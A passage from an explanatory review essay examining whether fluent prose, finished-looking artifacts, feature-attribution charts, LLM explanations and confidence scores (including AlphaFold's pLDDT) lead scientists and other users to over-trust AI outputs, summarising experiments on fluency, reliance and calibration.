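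Her trust could still rise in four ways. Clear prose is easy to read, and she may take that ease as a sign that the content is true. The typeset report looks as if someone has checked it. With the button, she no longer copies the numbers into a figure by hand, which is when she used to notice odd values. She may also assume that people who took such care over the interface took the same care over the statistics. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and little of it comes from experts judging work in their own field.

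### Fluent text feels true

Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easily people read or take something in. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, although the colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true.

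Other kinds of ease seem to have a similar effect. The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists an experiment in which people judged rhymed aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones. In another, people who read exercise instructions in an unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill.

Ease of processing is a reasonable cue to truth, because a statement that fits what a person already knows is usually easier to process than one that clashes with it. But people are bad at telling where the ease comes from, and may attribute it to the claim when it comes from the typeface.

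The colour effect was small, though, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be robust. In two new experiments in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues put at 0.49 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 70 studies. It may also affect people who know better. Fazio and colleagues found that prior knowledge did not fully protect people from the effect, and *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examines their work. Repetition might therefore matter for the biologist if a report gives its main finding in the summary, a caption and the discussion, but results for a sentence about a city may not carry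 over to twenty pages on gene expression.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 people recruited online read short, academic-style summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some summaries were true and others were fabricated, including one that featured an invented "Hua Dynasty". When participants saw only the text, they rated the fabrications 6.28 out of 10 for truth on average and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance.

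Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants used fluency as a substitute for truth, and some described doing so, including one who judged by "how the text was worded and flowed". But all the summaries were fluent, and the researchers had excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics, so participants had little else to judge by. The experiment shows that lay readers could not spot well-written fabrications unaided, but without a clumsily written version for comparison, it cannot show that good writing raised the ratings.

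### Why polish used to mean something

For most of history, readers could sensibly take good writing as a sign of good work, because writing well took time and skill, and people who had put both into a document had often put them into its contents too. Economists call this a costly signal. In the theory Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, a signal is informative when it is easier for capable people to send than for others, so mostly capable people send it.

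Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured one such signal, how closely a written proposal is tailored to the job, before and after the spread of large language models (LLMs). LLMs are AI models trained on text that write, answer questions and code in response to instructions. The study looked at coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and a price. Before LLMs, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

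After LLMs came into wide use, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and tailoring stopped predicting successful completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. Employers in that market hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

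Made-up numbers show how the same change could inflate a scientist's trust. Suppose that half of the analyses reaching a laboratory are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones are well presented, compared with 20% of the careless ones. Then

P(careful | well presented) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose everybody uses AI for the writing and figures, and 95% of both careful and careless analyses are well presented. The probability that a well-presented analysis is careful falls to 50%, the same as the scientist would have guessed without seeing it. If she still applies the old rule, she will put it at 80%. The analyses are no worse than before, but she now trusts most of the careless ones.

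Employers on Freelancer.com abandoned the old rule, and they could see fairly soon whether a job got done. A biologist who finds out after a year that an analysis was wrong will probably take longer to abandon a similar rule.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a related change in scientific papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, they used word patterns in the abstracts of preprints (papers posted before peer review) to identify those probably written with an LLM. Among preprints written without one, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among the LLM-assisted preprints, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

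The study cannot establish cause, its method of detecting LLM use is imperfect, and the models are now old. It also concerns complex writing, which is harder to read, so it provides evidence about the display of effort but little evidence about processing fluency. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. If so, it did not hide the weakness very well from reviewers, who gave those papers lower scores. The data do support the claim that elaborate prose has become a poor guide to quality.

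AI-assisted prose isn't a reliable sign of bad work either. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), which covers 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that such writing is not simply a marker of lower quality. A reader who distrusted everything well written would also be following a bad rule.

### Work that looks finished

Readers expect to correct a rough draft, but they may take the appearance of a typeset report with a contents page to mean that somebody has already corrected it. The largest body of data on this comes from *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. The index uses "fluency" to mean skill in working with AI, not processing fluency. It covers 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, from one week in January 2026. An AI classifier marked each conversation for 11 behaviours, such as clarifying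 a goal or checking a fact.

In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an *artifact*, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more direction but evaluated less.

| Behaviour | Difference when the conversation produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
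| Iterating on the work | +9.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning the AI's reasoning | −3.1 |

The drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Even under the least favourable assumption about how common the behaviours are, the smallest of the three drops is about twice its standard error. The drops are more surprising because iteration increased, and across the whole sample, users who iterated were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't.

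Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished, but it also gives two other explanations. People may ask for artifacts when accuracy matters less than looks or function, as with the layout of an app. They may also check the result in ways the classifier cannot detect, by running the code, testing the app or showing the draft to a colleague.

The last possibility is serious because running a program is often a better check than asking the model to explain it, so a drop in questions could accompany a rise in real checking. The index also doesn't record whether the artifacts contained errors, or whether anyone accepted them, so it doesn't measure over-reliance, only a habit that could make it more likely. Comparing the same users on the same task, with and without a finished-looking output, would help separate the three explanations.

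Specialists in scientific visualisation seem wary of altering an image just to make it look better. In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* (2026), experts rated how acceptable it was to alter the look of a scientific image in different settings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 2.21 for social media posts but only 0.96 for research papers. Scientists who use visualisations were more accepting of AI alterations than those who create them (2.31 against 1.66 on a scale from 0 to 5). The users may know less about what an alteration can hide, a concern that also applies to later evidence on scientists who treat a plot as proof of its own accuracy.

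### One click to approve

Some checks happen only because a task is awkward. A researcher who has to open a paper to copy a sentence from it will see the surrounding sentences. If a tool inserts the quotation automatically, it saves her that work, but she no longer sees the context. Designers of research tools try to restore such checks by adding *checkpoints*, where the software waits for the user's approval.

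Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, an AI system for systematic literature reviews, and describe it in *Usable Is Not Enough*. These reviews use a documented method to find and combine all the research on a question. The user must approve the search strategy, choose the papers to include and approve the final report before CoSLR continues. A single confirmation is enough at each point.

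Sixty-three people, mostly researchers and students in software engineering, tried the system for about 15 minutes. They rated its usability 3.78 out of 5 on average. Their trust in the summaries and reports "without additional human checking" averaged 3.02, with 22 of them (35%) answering 4 or 5. Those who expected to save more time also tended to report more trust, though the correlation was modest (0.30) and may only reflect a general enthusiasm for AI.

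The study by Islam and colleagues can't show that a pleasant interface led a third of its users to trust the summaries too much, or that the mandatory checkpoints failed to prevent this. It did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so we don't know whether a rating of 4 was too high. It also did not measure whether participants checked anything. Everyone used the same interface, so we can't tell whether a clumsier one would have earned less trust. Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the checkpoints, in which case a high rating was consistent with using the checkpoints properly.

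Trust in unchecked output was the lowest-rated of the positively worded items, which counts slightly against the worry. It hints that many participants could like the tool without believing everything it wrote. The results support only the narrow conclusion that requiring people to click "approve" doesn't guarantee they will think checking is necessary.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that did vary the interface. The participants, 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries, solved three problems with data from a simulated factory. Some used a dashboard of charts and tables, and others used an LLM chatbot with access to the same data. The chatbot users reported less mental effort, and on the easiest problem they took 81 seconds on average, compared with 118 for the dashboard users. Average accuracy was 76% with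 the chatbot and 73% with the dashboard, a difference that could be due to chance.

The chatbot users were more willing than the dashboard users to rely on their tool after verifying the information with another analytical tool, which seems a reasonable attitude to a chatbot. They were not detectably more willing to make a decision based solely on what it had told them. This suggests that less effort does not automatically produce more trust.

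This is some of the better evidence against the simple worry that an easier interface raises trust by itself, since the participants had relevant jobs and the two tools drew on the same data. Still, Figliè and colleagues asked about intentions and did not record how often people accepted a wrong output. The interfaces also differed in more than ease of use, because a dashboard keeps the evidence visible and a chatbot mostly doesn't. The chatbot's ease of use could therefore have raised trust while its opacity lowered it by a similar amount.

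### Good design as a sign of good engineering

People do use a tool's appearance to judge qualities they can't see. Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura, researchers at Hitachi in Tokyo, found that a design's apparent usability was more closely related to its beauty than to its actual usability. Inferring accuracy from good looks goes a step further, but the reasoning is similar. It was once fairly sound, because a small team that could afford a good interface could probably afford good testing too.

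A good interface is weaker evidence of reliability for AI tools because the people who build the interface often have no part in building the model. CoSLR and the factory chatbot both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another developer could put the same model behind a much uglier interface without necessarily changing its error rate on a given question.

An experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes suggests that users can rate a tool as more reliable without trusting it more. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested six ways of supporting users' decisions, with 18 participants in each group. One group saw images on which the AI had highlighted and labelled the areas it had used. Their average rating of the system's reliability rose from 5.28 before the task to 6.00 after it. Their average trust rating went from 5.33 to 5.06, a change that could be due to chance.

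The highlighting may not have caused the rise in perceived reliability, because participants had worked through 20 questions by the second rating and so had also seen more of the AI's answers. With only 18 people in the group, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in trust. Even so, researchers would have concluded that the display improved users' views of the AI if they had asked only about reliability, and that it had no effect if they had asked only about trust.

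Chen and colleagues also recorded what participants did when the AI was wrong. In 203 of these cases, participants started with the right answer, and in 94 of those (46%) they switched to a wrong one. The 46% figure measures over-reliance, but it pools all six groups, so it doesn't show whether highlighting increased or reduced over-reliance.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) isolates the effect of an interface feature more cleanly. Participants saw what they believed were an AI's attempts to find human faces in photographs, but the researchers had made the outputs by hand. Participants who could correct the system believed it was learning from them, but everyone saw the same outputs whatever feedback they gave. The chance to give feedback still affected how accurate people thought the system was and how much they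 trusted it, and the effect depended on how subjective the task was.

### Making the check cheaper

A strong argument in defense of good design is that an awkward interface doesn't make people careful. If the raw data are in a separate folder, in an unfamiliar format, the biologist probably won't look at them. A well-designed tool could open them beside the plot.

By the earlier calculation, plotting the raw data was worth half a day of her time if the chance of an error was above 0.4%. If a better interface cuts the time from four hours to twelve minutes, the threshold falls to 0.02%, so she has reason to check even a tool she trusts a great deal. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, easier checking reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, which supports this idea.

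CoSLR's participants wanted clearer links between the generated text and the papers behind it, and 70% would have preferred more opportunities to intervene manually. Islam and colleagues propose that some checkpoints should require users to do more than click, such as open a cited source or confirm a particular claim, and that designers should reserve these checkpoints for the stages where an error would do the most damage. This is close to cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they accept an answer but has drawbacks.

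Zhang and colleagues obtained the most striking result in favour of the reply with the summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. They showed some summaries with a sidebar that listed the sources and the number of verified claims ("5/5"), and others with a banner that labelled the text as AI-generated.

| What readers saw | Fabricated text (0–10) | True text (0–10) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
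| Text alone | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Count of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The sidebar changed only what surrounded the text, yet it helped lay readers tell true summaries from false ones far better than the banner did. The exact size of the difference is uncertain, partly because the sidebar appeared with only one fabrication, the one about matcha.

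The sidebar was also always right because the researchers set it by hand. They separately tested an automatic version on 200 AI answers. The probability that it scored a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one was 0.535, hardly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Readers given that version would often see a high score beside a false claim. If they responded as the experiment's participants did, the display would make fabrications more believable than they would be without it.

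So the reply is right that an interface can improve calibration, if what it displays is accurate or lets users check the output for themselves. A link to the passage behind a claim meets this condition because a reader can follow it and see whether the passage supports the claim. If the interface shows only a green tick that the user can't open, she has to trust a second system in order to judge the first. Designers also tend to make outputs easier to accept at the same time as they make them easier to check, and which effect is larger will differ from tool to tool.

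### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers would have to hold the outputs fixed, vary only the interface, and count how many wrong outputs experts accept to find out whether a better interface leads them to accept more errors. They might prepare 40 gene-expression analyses, ten with a serious error that biologists could detect from the supplied data, and randomly assign biologists to a plain or a polished interface. Both groups would get the same findings, data and means of checking.

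Random assignment would also spare the biologists from doing each analysis themselves first. If the groups differ only in the interface, a difference in how many wrong analyses they accept must come from the interface or from chance. The researchers would also need to count the correct analyses each group rejects, in case one version just makes people suspicious of everything.

Each of the four routes calls for a different change.

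| Route | What to vary while the findings stay the same | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text feels true | Clear or clumsy prose | Experts accept more wrong findings in clear prose |
| A finished look implies finished checking | Draft or publication layout | Experts open the raw data less often, and miss more errors, with the finished layout |
| A smooth workflow removes checks | Automatic or manual transfer of results | Experts catch fewer errors when the transfer is automatic |
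| Good design implies good engineering | Attractive or plain menus around the output | Experts expect higher accuracy on tasks they haven't seen the tool do |

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) has several parts of this design. It compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Labels from the same AI model appeared in four interfaces: the label alone, with written reasoning, with highlighted text, or with both. A fifth group worked without AI. But reasoning and highlighting give users new information and may also persuade them, so comparing these interfaces wouldn't isolate the effect of polish.

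The experiment would take a lot of experts' time. Suppose biologists accept 30% of the wrong analyses in the plain version and 40% in the polished one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 353 decisions on wrong analyses in each group, if all the decisions were independent. But decisions by the same person are usually correlated. With a modest correlation of 0.1 and ten wrong analyses per biologist, researchers would need about 68 biologists per group. If each analysis took 20 minutes to judge, the whole study would take some 1,800 hours of expert time. Showing every biologist both versions would reduce the number needed, though some would then guess the experiment's purpose.

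## Do explanations and confidence scores help experts judge an output?

An explanation or a confidence score gives the user something more to consider, whereas polish changes only how an output looks. If the biologist's agent wrote "92% confident" beside its finding about the gene and listed its reasons, she would at least know where to start checking. But the score and the reasons help her judge the finding only if they tend to differ between right and wrong findings, and if she can see the difference.

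### What a feature-attribution chart displays

Much of the research on explanations concerns *feature attribution*, which divides the credit for a model's prediction among its inputs. SHAP, a widely used software package, does this with a rule from game theory. Take a model that estimates the chance that a tissue sample came from a treated mouse. It has two inputs, the activity of one gene and the day on which the laboratory sequenced the sample. With neither input, its estimate is 50%. With only the gene's activity it is 60%, with only the day it is 80%, and with both it is 84%. SHAP goes through every order in which the inputs could be added and averages what each one contributes:

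credit for the gene = [(60 − 50) + (84 − 80)] / 2 = 7 points

credit for the day = [(80 − 50) + (84 − 60)] / 2 = 27 points

The two credits sum to 34 points, the difference between 84% and 50%. SHAP draws them as bars, a short one for the gene and a long one for the day.

The bars describe the model and are not direct evidence about mice. A biologist who knows that the sequencing day has no biological meaning would find them very useful, because she would realise that the model had learned the laboratory's timetable. Someone who took the bars for a biological finding might think up reasons why the day matters.

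### Eleven data scientists and a spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether such charts help professionals find faults. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and a charting tool. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a tool for generalised additive models, which are simple enough to plot each input's effect directly. The model used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

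The researchers had built in six problems that data scientists had told them were common. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model learned to associate age 38 with unusually high pay, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
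| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants caught the last two problems, which the researchers raised more or less outright, 18 times out of 22. They caught the other four, which required seeing something odd in the data or a chart, only 11 times out of 44. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

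One participant noticed the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another checked age with a separate statistical test and was satisfied when the result agreed with SHAP, but the test used the same altered data, so it was bound to agree. Several people trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two others largely gave up on the tools because the charts explained too little.

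Kaur and colleagues describe most of this as over-trust, which seems fair. But no group worked without the tools, so the study can't show that the charts made anyone worse at the job. SHAP and the other tool displayed the spike correctly, and four people caught it. The study does show that professionals can look at an accurate chart of a fault and find it reasonable.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts scrambled so that the least influential inputs appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did, and roughly two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably. For each type of chart, at most 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score on its axis meant. More experienced participants read the charts better and were less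 willing to deploy the model.

Charts may persuade people even when few can read them. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that explaining models also serves to build trust between colleagues. Some participants in the survey by Kaur and colleagues said they would use the charts to convince a customer, who would have even less chance of spotting a problem.

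### Following the right answers and the wrong ones

Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was far better at the task than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. In one experiment, people alone detected 51% of deceptive reviews correctly, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%.

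Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law-school admission test questions. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short written argument.

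In all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations produced no detectable further improvement. On beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% when an explanation of the AI's answer was added. People shown explanations accepted the AI's answer more often, whether or not it was right. On beer reviews and law questions, this made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

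Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of those errors were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed obvious mistakes and become wary of the AI. This fits the idea that explanations help people who already know enough to recognize when they are wrong.

The experiment provides some evidence that explanations don't help. It provides no evidence that confidence scores help, because no group saw the AI's answer without a score. The researchers also had to correct the scores for the review tasks beforehand, because the raw scores matched the AI's accuracy poorly.

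Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, compared real explanations with placebos, which were bar charts with bars of random length. They showed 796 online workers charts for two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. The workers chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP charts and 54.8% of the time with placebos. Most of this difference came from one version of the dataset, in which 69.5% of choices were right with SHAP and 60.2% with the placebo. In the other version, the figures were 52.6% and 49.5%. So the SHAP charts contained some information about which model was better, but novices could use little of it.

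Both experiments tested lay people, so they can't establish what an expert would do with a good explanation. Experiments in which clinicians saw explanations from deliberately biased AI models address that question more directly.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

The charts that Kaur and colleagues used were accurate, but *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's answer, may not be. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image-recognition network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, with random ones, starting with the last layer and working backwards. By the end the network could recognise nothing, so a map that reflected what it had learned should have looked completely different.

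Maps made with Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, while those made with plain gradients and GradCAM did change and so passed the test. With two other methods, the numbers behind the map became scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible, so a person judging by eye would have thought the explanation was intact.

Some of the maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained model. Such a map can mislead an expert because outlines usually fall in sensible places. If a map highlights the border of a tumour, a radiologist may conclude that the network based its answer on the tumour, although the same method might have highlighted that border for a network that had learned nothing.

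A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the result of the test depends on the task. On specially built images with several objects, only one of which determined the right label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. The 2018 result therefore doesn't justify rejecting the method for every task, though the warning about judging a map by eye still holds.

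In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that an after-the-fact explanation that completely matched a complex model would be another copy of the model, and that any other explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They conclude that experts should concentrate on verifying what AI systems produce. This seems too strong a case against explanations, because an incomplete explanation can be good enough for a particular purpose. The long bar for the sequencing day leaves out almost everything about how the model works, but it would still save a biologist from a bad mistake. Afroogh and colleagues also accept that such tools are useful for debugging. Their proposal to focus on verification has better support, including from experiments on explanations.

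### Reasons a reader can check

LLMs usually explain their answers without being asked. These explanations give reasons to believe the answer, but don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. Many users don't make that distinction. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers.

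The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 US adults. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, with the help of prepared LLM responses, half of which were wrong. Each response came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the LLM was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
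| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high in every row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

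Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so the perceived quality of the justification didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Responses with sources but no explanation averaged 4.45 when the answer was right and 3.90 when it was wrong.

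A source can contradict a wrong answer only if the reader opens it, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the LLM was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. All the links were real and relevant, which users can't take for granted.

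Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One response claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave the population of Brazil as 213 million and that of the continent as 430 million. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 69.7% of participants agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and they concerned different questions from the consistent ones, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

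Readers can check the Brazil figures with arithmetic, and the maze paths that Vasconcelos and colleagues used against the walls of the maze, without relying on the AI being right. Explanations like these let the user *verify* an answer. Others only make it *plausible*, because they would sound just as good if the answer were wrong. For example, if the biologist's agent writes that the treatment "activates a known pathway upstream of the gene", she learns only that the conclusion could be true. If the agent instead shows the gene's activity in each mouse, grouped by sequencing day, she can check whether the effect appears within each day.

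An explanation can be checkable without being faithful to the model's inner workings. For example, a path through a maze is just as easy to trace whether or not the AI found it that way. Someone deciding whether to use a single output mainly needs an easy way to find out if it is wrong, whereas repairing a model requires knowing what it really computes.

Dropping explanations that can't be checked would have a cost, however. According to the figures of Kim and colleagues, people who saw sources alone caught more wrong answers than people who also saw an explanation (31.8% against 23.1%), but they accepted fewer right ones. Which version leads to more correct decisions depends on how often the LLM is right. If a is the share of right answers, adding the explanation pays when

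79.9a + 23.1(1 − a) > 73.4a + 31.8(1 − a), so a > 0.57

If the LLM were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would reach the right answer 74% of the time with both explanations and sources, and 69% of the time with sources alone. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would therefore keep the explanations, even though they lead people to accept more of the LLM's wrong answers.

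### What a score of 90% should mean

A *confidence score* is a numerical estimate of how likely a tool's output is to be right. The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the tool is right. For example, about 90 of every 100 outputs marked 90% should be right. Calibrated trust is a property of the user, who may ignore even well-calibrated scores.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a tool that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 60%. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help a user decide which answers to check. A second tool might also be right on 60 of 100 answers, but give 50 of them a score of 96% and the other 50 a score of 24%. If its scores are calibrated, 48 of the higher-scored answers and 12 of the lower-scored ones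 are right. A user who checked only the lower-scored answers would find 38 of the 40 errors.

The ability of a tool's scores to separate right answers from wrong ones is called *discrimination*. It corresponds to what Lee and See called resolution in a person's trust. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for the tool that always prints 60% and about 0.88 for the other.

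In the published results that Yona and colleagues collected for LLMs answering factual questions, the AUC, which measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with well-calibrated scores, an AUC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25% would have to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. The loss becomes small only at 0.95 or more. A scientist who checks low-scoring outputs instead of discarding them faces a similar trade-off, because with scores like these she would spend much of her time confirming correct results.

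Yona and colleagues conjecture that LLMs answering from memory, without search or other tools, may never be able to avoid this, because they may never distinguish clearly enough between questions they can answer correctly and questions they can't.

### AlphaFold's score for each part of a protein

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It also gives a confidence score from 0 to 100, the pLDDT, for each amino acid in the chain (called a residue). Scientists have used this score on a very large scale. AlphaFold's public database labels scores above 90 as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as confident, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low.

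A pLDDT score is a prediction of another score, the lDDT, which researchers can calculate once they have an experimental structure to compare with. The lDDT is the average of the percentages of distances between a residue and its neighbours that match the experiment to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Good calibration therefore means that residues with a pLDDT of 90 should have an lDDT of about 90, not that they have a 90% chance of being right.

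On average, they come close. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, compared the two scores, averaged over each chain, for 10,795 protein chains. The best-fitting line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so a chain with a pLDDT of 90 would have an expected lDDT of 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, which means that pLDDT accounted for about 58% of the variation between chains. A biologist can therefore learn a lot from the score, though an individual prediction may be noticeably better or worse than its score implies.

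AlphaFold's pLDDT score is also easy to over-interpret, because it covers only how well each residue fits its surroundings. Many proteins consist of several compact parts, or domains, joined by flexible links. Each domain can have a pLDDT of 95 while the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold reports a separate measure for this, the predicted aligned error, but users who look only at the coloured structure will miss it. A high pLDDT doesn't show that the protein would keep its shape when it binds a drug or acquires a mutation. A low score doesn't always mean the prediction failed, since very low scores often mark stretches that have no fixed shape in nature.

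Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with data from X-ray crystallography. Many matched closely, but even some very high-confidence predictions were distorted overall or wrong in local detail. The researchers recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

Unlike the developers of a general-purpose assistant, AlphaFold's developers could train its confidence score, pLDDT, against thousands of experimental structures, and they could measure how far a prediction was from the real shape. No comparable archive exists of twenty-page gene-expression analyses with every error marked. A "92% confident" beside the biologist's finding might look like a pLDDT score without having been tested nearly as well.

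### The model's confidence and the reader's

Most LLM users see no confidence score and have to judge the model's confidence from its prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between models' internal confidence in their answers and readers' confidence in those answers. They calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, then had 301 US adults read the models' answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right.

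The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of this information. People who read those explanations distinguished right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was highest with a long explanation, lower with a short one and lowest with none. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", which is no real difference.

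Changing the wording helped readers judge the AI's answers. When the models' responses began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, those estimates were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. These were lay people facing questions up to professional level, and when they overruled the AI they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right in 39% of the same cases. A warning that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the person can find a better answer. An expert often can, so the benefit might be larger for experts, but the study didn't test them. The models it used, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o,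 are also several generations old.

Yona and colleagues want developers to make this kind of match a goal. In their proposal, "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well give a different one. This is more achievable than eliminating errors, because it depends only on the model's own state. Yona and colleagues accept that it would not help with errors the model makes consistently, and say that only better knowledge can fix these "honest mistakes". This limitation could be serious for the biologist, because an agent might misunderstand her experimental design in the same way every time.

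### Guessing and declining to answer

The crudest way for a model to express doubt is to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that tests AI models, measures how often they do so when they should. It has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and its *hallucination rate* is

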